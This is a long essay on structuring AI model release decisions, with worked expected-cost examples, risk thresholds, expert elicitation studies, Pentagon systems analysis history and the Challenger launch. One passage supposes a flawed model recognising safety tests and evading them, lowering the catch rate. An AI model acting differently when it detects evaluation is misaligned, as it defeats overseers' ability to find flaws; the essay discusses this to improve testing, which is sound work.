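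A staged release gives the model to selected customers for 60 days, which costs 60 in delay. If the model is flawed, it does 200 of harm in that time. The company has a 70% chance of catching the flaw, and the example ignores the cost of repairing it. Otherwise the flaw goes on to full release. The expected cost is:

60 + p(200 + 0.3 × 2000) = 800p + 60 = 140

The company could instead test for 30 days before releasing to anyone. The test catches 80% of flaws and gives a false alarm on 5% of sound models. Any alarm, true or false, leads to 60 more days of work. The expected cost is:

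30 + p(0.2 × 2000 + 0.8 × 60) + (1 − p)(0.05 × 60)
= 30 + 448p + 3 − 3p
= 445p + 33 = 77.5

Withholding the model costs 300 in lost benefits, whether or not it has a flaw.

| Option | Expected cost | p = 0.01 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2000p | 20 | 200 | 600 |
| Staged release, 60 days | 800p + 60 | 68 | 140 | 300 |
| Test for 30 days | 445p + 33 | 37.5 | 77.5 | 166.5 |
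| Withhold | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Testing is the cheapest option at p = 0.10. It beats immediate release when:

445p + 33 < 2000p
33 < 1555p
p > 0.021

Testing is therefore the best option when the probability of a flaw, p, is between about 2.1% and 60%. Above 60%, withholding is better. Testing is better than this particular staged release at every p. If the builders think p is 5% and the analysts think it is 15%, both groups should still choose testing.

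The test's catch rate deserves more attention. Call it s. At p = 0.10, testing costs:

30 + 0.1(2000(1 − s) + 60s) + 0.9 × 0.05 × 60 = 232.7 − 194s

This equals the staged release's 140 when s = 92.7/194, or about 0.48, so staged release is better if the test catches fewer than about 48% of flaws. Evaluation awareness could bring the rate that low. If the test catches 80% of flaws when the model mistakes it for real use and none when the model recognises it, the rate falls to 48% when a flawed model recognises the test about 40% of the time. The analysts would do better to investigate how often a flawed model would recognise the test than to refine p.

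Changing the baseline can also reverse the ranking, even with no new information about the model. If criminals could do 80% of the harm with a rival's model anyway, the marginal harm of a flaw falls from 2,000 to 400 after full release, and from 200 to 40 during a staged release. Releasing now, as the builders planned, becomes the best option, with an expected loss of 40, compared with 45.5 for testing and 76 for staged release.

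### What more testing is worth

The value of information is the improvement the decider can expect from acting on what they learn. In the example, the best option without the test is staged release, with an expected cost of 140. The test lowers the expected cost to 77.5, including its 30 days of delay, so it is worth 62.5, or 92.5 before counting the delay. The company should be willing to wait up to 92 days for the same test.

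If the company could find out immediately and for free whether the model was flawed, it would delay only to fix a real flaw, at an expected cost of 60p, or 6. An investigation can therefore be worth at most 140 − 6 = 134.

If the test finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 10% to about 2.3%, because 87.5% of all models pass the test, including the 2% that are flawed but go undetected. A second test is then slightly better than immediate release, by about 2.5, but only if it can catch flaws the first one missed, since asking the same questions again would waste 30 days.

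Active Site, a research group, ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models from mid-2025 improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports how both groups of forecasters reacted to the results. Most slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and after they had also seen each other's forecasts, the range of estimates was notably narrower. They estimated that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

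A release unit should ask for that kind of statement before paying for a test. If a fivefold result would raise p from 10% to 20%, the company in the example would still choose the 30-day test, so the trial wouldn't be worth its cost for this decision. It might be worth a lot for a decision about open weights.

### Where the calculation can mislead

Past launches give a rough starting point for p, the chance that a model has a serious flaw at all, but there have been few of them and the models keep changing. The 3/n rule doesn't supply p, because it bounds how often a model fails per trial. The costs in the example rise in a straight line with p, so only the average of p affects the ranking. An even chance of 2% or 18% gives the same ranking as a firm 10%. But if careful people's averages fall on both sides of the 2.1% crossing point, the analysts should say that the evidence doesn't settle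 the choice. If they publish the crossing point, anyone who wants to launch will know they need only argue p down to 2%.

Catastrophic losses are harder to account for. If releasing now had a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster (1,000,000 in the example's units), the cost of immediate release would rise from 200 to 201. If the chance were one in 10,000, the cost would be 300, the same as withholding. No realistic amount of testing can distinguish between these two probabilities, so the total may depend mostly on a guess. For losses such as human extinction, the dollar value is also a guess.

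Staged release is attractive only because the company has a 70% chance of catching the flaw and withdrawing the model. It can't withdraw published weights. The analysts need to include the value of being able to choose again later, which a calculation that stops at the launch leaves out.

Adding up losses also treats a dollar lost by a hospital that never used the model as equal to a dollar gained by a customer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries deal with this. For example, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for places with vulnerable people, such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A unit can at least break down the gains and losses by group. If an option wins only because customers gain more than outsiders lose, the decider should know that before choosing it.

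Delay may cost only the company. If customers use a rival's product for two months, the company loses their money but the customers lose little. Suppose only a fifth of the delay and withholding costs are losses to society. Withholding then costs 60, staged release 92, testing 47.5 and immediate release still 200. Testing remains best, but withholding moves from last place to second, and testing now beats immediate release once p exceeds about 0.4%. Delay can also cost society more than it costs the company, because customers may gain much more than they pay, and security teams could use the model to fix software before criminals attack it. The memo needs one column for the company and another for everyone affected.

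### Fixed limits and scores

Ranking by expected loss allows any risk if the benefits are large enough. Many regulators of dangerous industries set a limit instead. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Another common rule is to accept a risk once it is as low as reasonably practicable.

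In the example, the chance of a flawed model reaching full release is 10% if the company releases now, 3% after a staged release and 2% after testing. A 1% limit on this chance would rule out all three and leave only withholding the model, which costs almost four times as much as testing. But the limit would also give the analysts a reason to look for another option, such as two tests with independent errors, which would reduce the chance to 0.4%.

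The best argument for such a limit is that the company sets it before it has a finished model and a launch date. Koessler and colleagues expect limits to prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable and to ensure that companies act on their risk estimates. However, a company that can't change the limit has an incentive to estimate the risk as low. Someone must also decide how much risk the public should bear in return for which benefits, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to do that.

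*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because a model's abilities are easier to measure than the harm it will cause. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making a threshold specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. The drawback of a capability threshold is that crossing it triggers safeguards without showing how much risk they remove.

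Anthropic has moved away from fixed limits. Its first policy, as GovAI recounts, required predefined safeguards at each capability level and a pause if they weren't ready. The current policy requires Anthropic to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's reason is that one company can't keep the risk from the whole industry low. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to restore its pause commitments and adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk.

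Multi-criteria scoring is a third way to choose. The analysts score each option on several criteria, such as safety, benefit to users and reversibility, then add up the scores, weighted by each criterion's importance. This method can include things that have no sensible price. It also lets the decision-maker set the weights openly, instead of leaving the analysts to set them implicitly through dollar values.

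A small change in the weights can change which option gets the highest total, though. Suppose testing scores 8 out of 10 for safety and 3 for what the company would learn about real use, and staged release scores 6 and 9. If safety counts for 80% of the total and learning for 20%, testing wins by 7.0 to 6.6. At 70% and 30%, staged release wins by 6.9 to 6.5. Scoring also lets a high mark for usefulness make up for a serious danger, and committee members can agree on a score of 6 while meaning different things by it.

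These methods work better together. Analysts can first use a limit to remove options with an intolerable chance of catastrophe, especially irreversible ones, and then rank the rest by expected loss. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes a similar approach to open weights. It calls for rigorous cost-benefit analysis of releases, but considers it irresponsible to publish a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Scores are most useful for showing the decision-maker what a dollar total leaves out, and analysts should report them separately rather than add them up.

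### How well anyone can estimate the numbers

In the most detailed attempt so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable state agencies. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. They estimated these factors first without AI, then with AI that could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty.

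The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how the estimates are collected from experts, who first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group, then answer again. In the cyber study, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. A single attack model needed 50 estimates from each person, so the human experts worked on only one of the nine attack models. For the others, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

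In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The method may partly explain why risk fell in the other two. The simulated experts sometimes gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some very high values and so lowered the average.

For the attack that both groups assessed, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten because the estimates are multiplied together. Two people who differ by a factor of only 1.8 in the same direction on each of four quantities end up tenfold apart. The humans also made mistakes, including one who gave a figure that was a third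 of the value without AI, apparently having ignored that value. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

A smaller study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question. They thought the models of the time might raise the chance of successfully developing and deploying malware by 5–10%.

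Estimates for biology vary too. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to surpass people on that test only after 2030, but it already had. In the wet-lab forecasts, generalists with strong forecasting records did better than biosecurity and virology experts. A unit that asks only subject specialists may therefore get a poor picture of current AI, even if the specialists know pathogens well.

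GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a test result to estimate an expected loss. If AI helps more undergraduates make a virus as complex as influenza, it estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That amounts to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or a loss of about $100 billion. The version on GovAI's website gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion. The two versions reach similar totals from different assumptions. Dividing deaths by the added probability gives an average epidemic of about 1.4 million deaths in the first version and 2 million in the website version. Six subject experts and five top forecasters who reviewed the work arrived at similar medians, with high uncertainty.

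Publishing numerical risk estimates lets other people find the mistakes in them, although precise-looking numbers can mislead. MIRI, a research institute that is highly critical of AI developers, has invited them to publicly quantify their beliefs about catastrophe, and predicts that those beliefs would prove poorly justified. Anthropic (2026) says its risk reports quantify risk across its deployed models, but its policy requires only an overall risk assessment and does not require a probability.

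A tenfold range can still be useful for a release decision if the analysts work out where the ranking of the options changes. In the invented example, testing is best if a flaw would do $2 billion of harm, but releasing now would be best if the harm were $200 million, and withholding would be best if it were $20 billion. If p stays at 0.10 and the harm during the staged release changes in proportion, testing is best when a flaw would do between about $470 million and $13 billion of harm. The analysts can give the decider that range and ask the people who disagree about the harm whether any of them would put it outside the range.

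## Sixty years of options analysis at the Pentagon

The best documented in-house unit for analyzing options dates from 1961, when Robert McNamara left the presidency of Ford to become US secretary of defense. Military planners at the Pentagon planned in terms of missions, units and weapons, while civilian staff budgeted by categories such as personnel and construction. Nobody had worked out what each mission cost, so McNamara couldn't compare different ways of carrying it out.

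McNamara's comptroller, or chief budget official, was Charles Hitch, an economist from RAND, a research organisation that did much of its work for the Air Force. Hitch recruited Alain Enthoven, a 30-year-old RAND colleague who had moved to the Pentagon the year before, frustrated that RAND's studies were filed away and changed nothing. Enthoven's group compared alternatives by cost and effect, a method they called systems analysis. In 1965 McNamara made the group a separate office and Enthoven an assistant secretary. McNamara wanted the analysts to stay after he left, and he expected the next administration's comptroller to be an accountant with little interest in their work.

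### What the services sent in

In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968), Enthoven said that the department's staff had previously produced one solution, which the secretary accepted or rejected. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, recommended forces without giving their cost, and the budget staff recommended budgets without specifying what forces they would buy. Enthoven's office priced the chiefs' forces, worked out which forces the budget staff's totals would pay for, and added several options in between. The gap between the chiefs' recommendations and the budget could be very large. In 1968 the chiefs agreed on forces costing $110 billion, although the department had asked Congress for just under $80 billion the year before and received less.

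The services had also been sending the secretary the conclusions of their studies but not the studies themselves. When McNamara considered demanding the full studies, Enthoven advised against it because he thought the authors would come under pressure to twist their results. McNamara demanded them anyway and told Enthoven that it was Enthoven's job to keep them honest. From then on, all interested parties could read each study and look for hidden assumptions. Enthoven later said he was glad to have lost the argument. His worry was reasonable, though, and it also applies at AI developers, where engineers may write less down if they know analysts will read it.

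The office's main product was the Draft Presidential Memorandum, a paper from McNamara to the president on one part of the defence programme. *Adapting to Flexible Response*, an official history from the defence secretary's own historical office, describes the yearly cycle. In spring the chiefs submitted a plan with the strategy and forces they wanted, and the services could propose changes to the department's five-year programme. The analysts grouped hundreds of budget items by mission, so that bombers and missiles meant for the same targets appeared side by side. In early autumn McNamara sent the drafts to the chiefs and the services for criticism, then revised them. At the end of the year he and the chiefs met the president. The number of memoranda grew from 3 in 1961 to 16 by 1968.

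In 1967, McNamara added a shorter document for individual weapons, the Development Concept Paper, mainly to weed out unpromising projects as early as possible. It set out the options in 10 to 20 pages, with the financial, managerial and technical risks of each. It also proposed thresholds for cost, new technology and changes in the threat. If a project crossed one, the secretary had to decide again. A release memo could set similar thresholds.

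### Bombers or missiles

In early August 1961 the chiefs sent McNamara a five-year plan for nuclear forces in which they disagreed about the right number of every major weapon. He asked them to reconsider, and they sent back the same disagreements. In late September he circulated a memorandum written by Hitch's analysts.

The analysts compared forces by how many targets they could destroy. For each weapon, they estimated the chance that it would survive an enemy attack, work properly and get through the defences. They made optimistic, median and pessimistic versions of these estimates. The range matters because these chances are multiplied together. In an invented example, a weapon with an 80% chance at each of the three steps succeeds about 51% of the time, but one with a 50% chance at each step succeeds only 12.5% of the time. The analysts thought the truth very probably lay between their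 optimistic and median cases.

They found that the larger forces the services wanted would cost an extra $10 billion and destroy very few additional targets. To see why, suppose there are 1,000 targets and each warhead has an even chance of destroying the one it is aimed at. The first 1,000 warheads destroy 500 targets, the next 1,000 destroy 250, and the third 1,000 destroy 125, though each batch costs the same.

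They also found that missiles were the better weapon against most targets, including all the most important ones. For the price of 45 more B-52 bombers, the department could buy either 250 Minuteman missiles in hardened, dispersed sites or six Polaris submarines carrying 16 missiles each. McNamara kept refining the method and eventually capped the force at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 630 B-52s and 41 Polaris submarines. He thought the Air Force had no objective analysis to support its arguments for many more missiles and a new bomber.

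McNamara could see from the memorandum what each additional weapon would achieve, which the chiefs' plan had not shown. But target destruction is a narrow measure. It leaves out that a bomber, unlike a missile, can turn back after launch, and that bombers can also be used in conventional war, as B-52s later were in Vietnam. Analysts who compare options on one measure need to consider separately what else each option can do.

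The analysts also helped show which disagreements mattered. When the department was considering a defence of American cities against Soviet missiles, McNamara told Enthoven and the secretary of the Army to go through their conflicting calculations together. They had to agree on the arithmetic, write down where their judgements still differed and why, and calculate how much each difference changed the result. They began with dozens of disputes, most of which turned out to make little difference. The Soviet Union's reaction to the defence mattered a great deal, but hardly anyone had been discussing it. The analysts concluded that an extensive defence would be futile, and McNamara agreed.

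Sometimes a rough lower limit was enough. Coal producers and railways wanted tighter restrictions on imported oil, which they said would create jobs in Appalachia. Enthoven's economists couldn't calculate the exact cost per job, but they showed that electricity users in the Northeast would pay at least $12,000 a year for each one, and probably many times that, so there had to be cheaper ways to create jobs. The government didn't act on the proposal, though Enthoven thought this was probably because the analysis also showed that nuclear power would soon make the question irrelevant.

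### The objections

Many officers thought young civilians with no experience of war were overruling people who had it. General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force, worried in 1962 that the new system might replace "mature military judgment". Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's first nuclear submarines, told Congress in 1968 that the analysts' studies read like "the rules of a game of classroom logic". Six days later, Congressman Porter Hardy said Enthoven was "the most dangerous man we have in Government today" if the studies really had no significant military input.

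Enthoven answered that he only made recommendations and the secretary decided. He also argued that officers, whose careers depend on rank and discipline, have little freedom to contradict their own service, while civilian analysts had no position to promote and could ask harder questions. *How much is enough?* (1971), the full defence he later published with his colleague K. Wayne Smith, includes a chapter on why a secretary needs independent analysts.

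Enthoven was right about the officers' incentives, and the chiefs' split plan of 1961 supports him. But his analysts were independent only of the services and not of McNamara. By 1967 and 1968, according to the OSD Historical Office, many military leaders believed that the memoranda mainly justified force levels that McNamara's staff had already chosen. The claim that Enthoven only gave advice was formally true, but it meant less when McNamara usually took that advice and, according to critics in Congress, rarely accepted the military's.

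Critics also thought the method favoured whatever could be counted. Enthoven believed that numbers, even uncertain ones, made for the clearest thinking, but he described analysis as the servant of judgement. He said that the problems he worked on had no best answer, and that he aimed to avoid disaster and gross waste. That aim was sensible, but the calculations could still give false confidence. McNamara and Enthoven had calculated that 18 Army divisions, 4 Marine divisions, 23 Air Force fighter wings and 15 aircraft carriers could fight in Southeast Asia, reinforce Europe and carry out a small operation elsewhere. The chiefs disputed this. In January 1968 North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, and a week later the communists launched the Tet offensive across South Vietnam. The reserve left in the United States could supply one airborne division, one and a third Marine divisions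 with their aircraft, and 12 fighter squadrons. The government had just called up eight of those squadrons, and McNamara described their aircraft as "cats and dogs".

The services also learned to use the method for their own purposes, which at first improved their work. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told McNamara that their 1963 plan, which compared alternatives in the new format, was the most thorough he had seen. Later they often invented categories to fit the data that supported the forces they already wanted. An Air Force general joked that "our program is cost-effective no matter what the cost". Builders at an AI developer could also invent categories to support the decisions they want once they learn what the analysts count.

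The Vietnam war did the office the most damage. Enthoven argued from statistics that heavier bombing of North Vietnam would be ineffective, and officers replied that the real problem was civilian limits on the bombing. But the office had little to do with how the government fought the war. Enthoven said in 1968 that his work concerned forces several years ahead and kept him out of current crises. This is a fair defence of his analysts, but it also means the department made its most important decisions of the decade largely without them.

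### After McNamara

McNamara left in February 1968. Melvin Laird, who became secretary in January 1969, returned the job of drawing up programmes to the services, which worked within budget ceilings. The Systems Analysis office now reviewed those programmes instead of drafting alternatives. The office had only an acting head for Laird's first year.

The office took the name Program Analysis and Evaluation in the 1970s. Its standing varied with the secretary, and between 1973 and 1993 its head lost the rank of assistant secretary four times and regained it three times. The office survived, and one director, David Chu, ran it from 1981 to 1993 under both Caspar Weinberger and Dick Cheney. Even secretaries who disliked McNamara's style needed someone to tell them what the services' plans would cost. McNamara's budgeting system also survived, with many changes.

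In 2009 Congress unanimously passed the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act, which turned the office into Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE). The president appoints its director, subject to Senate confirmation. CAPE carries out or reviews an independent cost estimate for every major weapons programme. It also guides and evaluates the analysis of alternatives, a study done early in a programme to compare ways of meeting a military need. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024) lists CAPE as having 157 staff and a 2023 budget of $67.9 million. That is about 4 cents for every $100 of weapons purchases in the department's next budget request.

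In 2023 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would have abolished CAPE, along with the legal requirement for independent cost estimates. Some members had complained that the office was not open about its role and seldom discussed large budget questions with Congress before they became a problem. The Biden administration strongly opposed abolition. The final law kept the office but ordered the defence secretary to set up a separate team, the Program Evaluation Competitive Analysis Cell, to challenge CAPE's methods, assumptions and data.

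### How good the estimates have been

The Biden administration credited CAPE with reducing median cost growth in weapons programmes from 27% to 3% since 2009. If CAPE caused even part of that reduction, it has saved far more than it cost. But the administration cited the figures while defending the office, the 2009 Act changed other rules at the same time, and newer programmes have had less time to go over budget. The median also doesn't show how large the worst overruns are. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that 14 of 35 selected programmes accounted for $50 billion in projected cost increases.

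Another problem is that cost growth is measured against a programme's original baseline, which often comes from CAPE's own analysis. If CAPE persuades the department to start from a higher, more realistic estimate, measured growth falls but the weapon costs as much as before. The realistic estimate is still valuable, because the secretary learns the likely price before committing to the weapon.

Michael Payne, then CAPE's acting director, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written answers (*Advance Policy Questions for Michael Payne*) that the median difference between CAPE's estimates and the services' had been about 2% since the Act. He wrote that when the estimates differ, the usual reasons are different assumptions about how mature the technology is, how efficient production will be, how long the work will take and how to apply past cost data.

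A gap of 2% might mean that the services stopped making optimistic estimates once they knew somebody would check. It might also mean that the check has become less independent. CAPE delegates some of its estimating to the services when it has too much work, and both sides have better cost data from contractors than they used to. Because two forecasts can agree and both be wrong, each side's estimates need to be compared with the final cost of the same weapons, and neither of these figures is based on that comparison. A safety analysis unit could start such a record with its first launch by writing down its own predictions and the builders', then checking both a few months later.

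The evidence on analyses of alternatives is less favourable. In 2009 GAO found that most of the major programmes it reviewed had skipped the analysis or considered only a narrow range of options. Programmes that had considered a broad range tended to do better on cost and schedule, though good managers may be more likely to consider many options. Those programmes began before CAPE existed, but in June 2026 GAO reported that the department still accepts flawed business cases (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster Before the Next War Arrives?*). GAO attributes this to the budget process, which rewards people for awarding large contracts quickly and makes the department commit money for years ahead before it fully understands a programme's business case.

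McNamara had seen this danger in the 1960s. After he stopped the B-70 bomber, the chiefs asked for $10 million to begin defining a contract for another bomber. He refused because he expected it to turn into a commitment to spend up to $2 billion on development and then $6 billion to $8 billion on production. Comparing options has little effect once an organisation has committed to one of them. Promising customers a launch date could commit an AI developer in the same way.

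Staffing may explain some of the weakness. A 2018 RAND study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that CAPE had too few people and too little data to do all the cost work the law requires, or to do it rigorously. Payne told the Senate that he had enough people for the office's existing duties but that its computer systems were antiquated.

### CAPE in 2026

At Payne's confirmation hearing in November 2025, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, told him he would inherit a "fractured relationship with Congress" (Bertuca 2025, *GOP senators press nominee on cost assessment shop's 'biases'*). Republican senators accused CAPE of preferring advocacy to analysis. Some critics have a stake in CAPE's conclusions: Wicker represents Mississippi, where a shipyard builds amphibious warships, and the hearing took place during a dispute over those ships. But Defense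 Daily's *SASC Presses CAPE Director Nominee To Finish Required Reforms, Avoid Biases* reported that Payne acknowledged seeing cases of bias himself. He also wrote that people often saw CAPE as going beyond its mission, and promised to return it to its statutory duties.

By September 2025, almost two years after Congress ordered the creation of a team to check CAPE's work, nobody had notified Congress that the team existed. Payne said the team should not report to him. The Senate confirmed him on 18 December 2025, and he took office in January.

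The office has always depended on its patrons. Under McNamara it drafted the department's main decisions, and under Laird it commented on other people's drafts, although its skills had hardly changed. The 2009 Act gave it duties that a secretary can't cancel, but also made it more dependent on Congress, and one chamber voted to abolish it 14 years later. A statute also doesn't guarantee that a secretary will listen to the office or keep it staffed. For example, the Pentagon's operational testing office kept its legal powers when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff in 2025. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or ended, but the remaining staff told GAO that they were covering more weapons,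 often outside their expertise.

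## How findings and dissent reach the decision maker

Robert McNamara read his analysts' memoranda closely and argued with the analysts himself. But most analysts reach the decision maker through a short paper and one meeting, often after several managers have summarised their work. NASA lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts after engineers' concerns did not reach senior decision makers intact. It changed its procedures after each accident, so its record is a good test of which changes help.

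### The options memo

An options memo is a short paper that sets out a decision-maker's choices and what each would probably lead to. A usable one is two or three pages long and contains:

- the decision, the deadline and the name of the person deciding
- the choices, including at least one that the builders didn't propose
- the effects of each choice, measured the same way
- how confident the analysts are, and why
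- the assumption that matters most to the ranking
- any dissent, in the dissenter's own words
- a line for the decision-maker to sign, with the chosen option and the reason

The dissenter should write the objection, because people who summarise an objection they disagree with tend to make it milder or easier to answer. If an executive has to sign the objection before launch, it is hard for them to claim later that nobody mentioned the risk. The signature requirement also means that a launch can't go ahead just because nobody at the meeting said no. However, a written objection can turn up in a lawsuit, so some executives will prefer to hear bad news in person. If the company allows this, it will have no record of what its leaders knew.

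### Recommending, or only setting out effects

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) advises Congress but does not recommend policies, a practice that its first director, Alice Rivlin, established after Congress created the office in 1974. CBO estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. It also publishes long lists of ways to reduce the deficit, with arguments for and against each.

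The Congressional Budget Office works for both parties, and if it endorsed a bill, the bill's opponents would stop trusting its numbers. Its estimates can still be very influential. In March 2017 it estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people without insurance by 2026. Opponents cited the figure repeatedly, and the effort failed in the Senate that July, though the bill had other problems too. Politicians also learn to write laws that will get a good estimate. The 2017 tax law let most of its cuts for individuals expire after 2025, which kept its official cost within the limits Congress had set.

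A safety analysis unit has one main client, so it has less reason to avoid recommendations. The builders will certainly make a recommendation, and a table of effects may persuade the decision maker less than a confident colleague who wants to launch. Recommending also commits analysts to a position that others can later check. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, a report on the Challenger inquiry, quotes a complaint that many of those involved in the launch decision had said "maybe" or declined to vote. The speaker thought the process should require people to take a stand and should record it.

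The best argument against analysts recommending a decision is that the choice depends partly on values. In the invented release decision discussed earlier, counting only a fifth of the cost of delay as a loss to society greatly strengthened the case for testing first. Analysts have no special authority to say whose losses should count. Analysts who have recommended delay three times in a row may also start to interpret the evidence in favor of another delay.

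The unit can describe the effects first, then make a recommendation on a separate line and state the values behind it. A chief executive who disagrees with those values can then reject the recommendation without disputing the facts.

### Probability words, confidence and evidence

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

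Fifty years later, a flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons contained statements of confidence that the analysts hadn't explained. The National Intelligence University describes how that estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress to demand, in 2004, that intelligence agencies express uncertainty properly. The agencies wrote this into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The later version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees the agencies, fixes what the words mean:

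| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |

Confidence depends on how good the evidence is, which makes it different from probability. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in an estimate that there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers would confuse them.

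Analysts also have to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on one assumption, they must explain what would follow if it were wrong. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 requests in a test. The refusals are evidence, the claim that the requests resemble real attacks is an assumption, and the conclusion that the model will rarely help criminals is a judgement.

It isn't clear how much difference the probability scale has made in practice. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it, and finds it restrictive and cumbersome. The contributor says much of the best work is a quick email or phone call. Their own usage is a fair argument for having the official bands, though, because they use "quite unlikely" to mean less than 30%, a range that includes parts of three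 bands.

The scale is too coarse for release decisions, though. "Almost no chance" covers probabilities above and below 2.1%, the threshold at which the best option changes in the invented example. The scale also has no term for one in ten thousand, which could be an alarming probability for a catastrophe. A release memo should therefore give the number and can add the word.

### Challenger

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, learned that the next morning's launch would take place in freezing weather, with a forecast temperature of about 26°F. Rubber O-rings sealed the booster joints against hot gas. On the coldest launch so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F, more soot had blown past a seal than on any other flight.

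The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs that evening's conference call between Thiokol and two NASA centres. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold would harden the rubber and make it seal more slowly. Someone asked him to quantify his concern, but he couldn't, because he still didn't have the data he had been trying to get since October. Someone else pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, still recommended against launching below 53°F.

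NASA's managers objected. George Hardy of the Marshall Space Flight Center said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realised that nobody was listening. Then Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers.

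Lund later explained that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that the booster was ready to fly, but that night its staff tried to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. Under the usual rule, the lack of data at 26°F would have been a reason to wait.

When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Mulloy then phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, but only to discuss bad weather for the ships that would recover the boosters. He considered the O-ring question settled at his own level. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the senior official responsible for the launch, heard about the engineers' objection or knew that Mulloy had waived an O-ring launch restriction six times in a row. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. The commission thought it highly unlikely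 that the people in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The engineers' case left out data that an analyst could have added. The people on the call compared only the flights with O-ring damage, and among those flights temperature seemed to matter little. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, using figures that NASA and Thiokol already had on the night of the call. All four launches with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. The real odds are less striking because the commission chose its temperature cutoff after seeing the data.

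No one set out the options either. Mulloy's remark about April concerned a permanent rule, but the decision at hand was whether to wait for a warmer day. An options memo would have listed those as separate choices.

### Columbia

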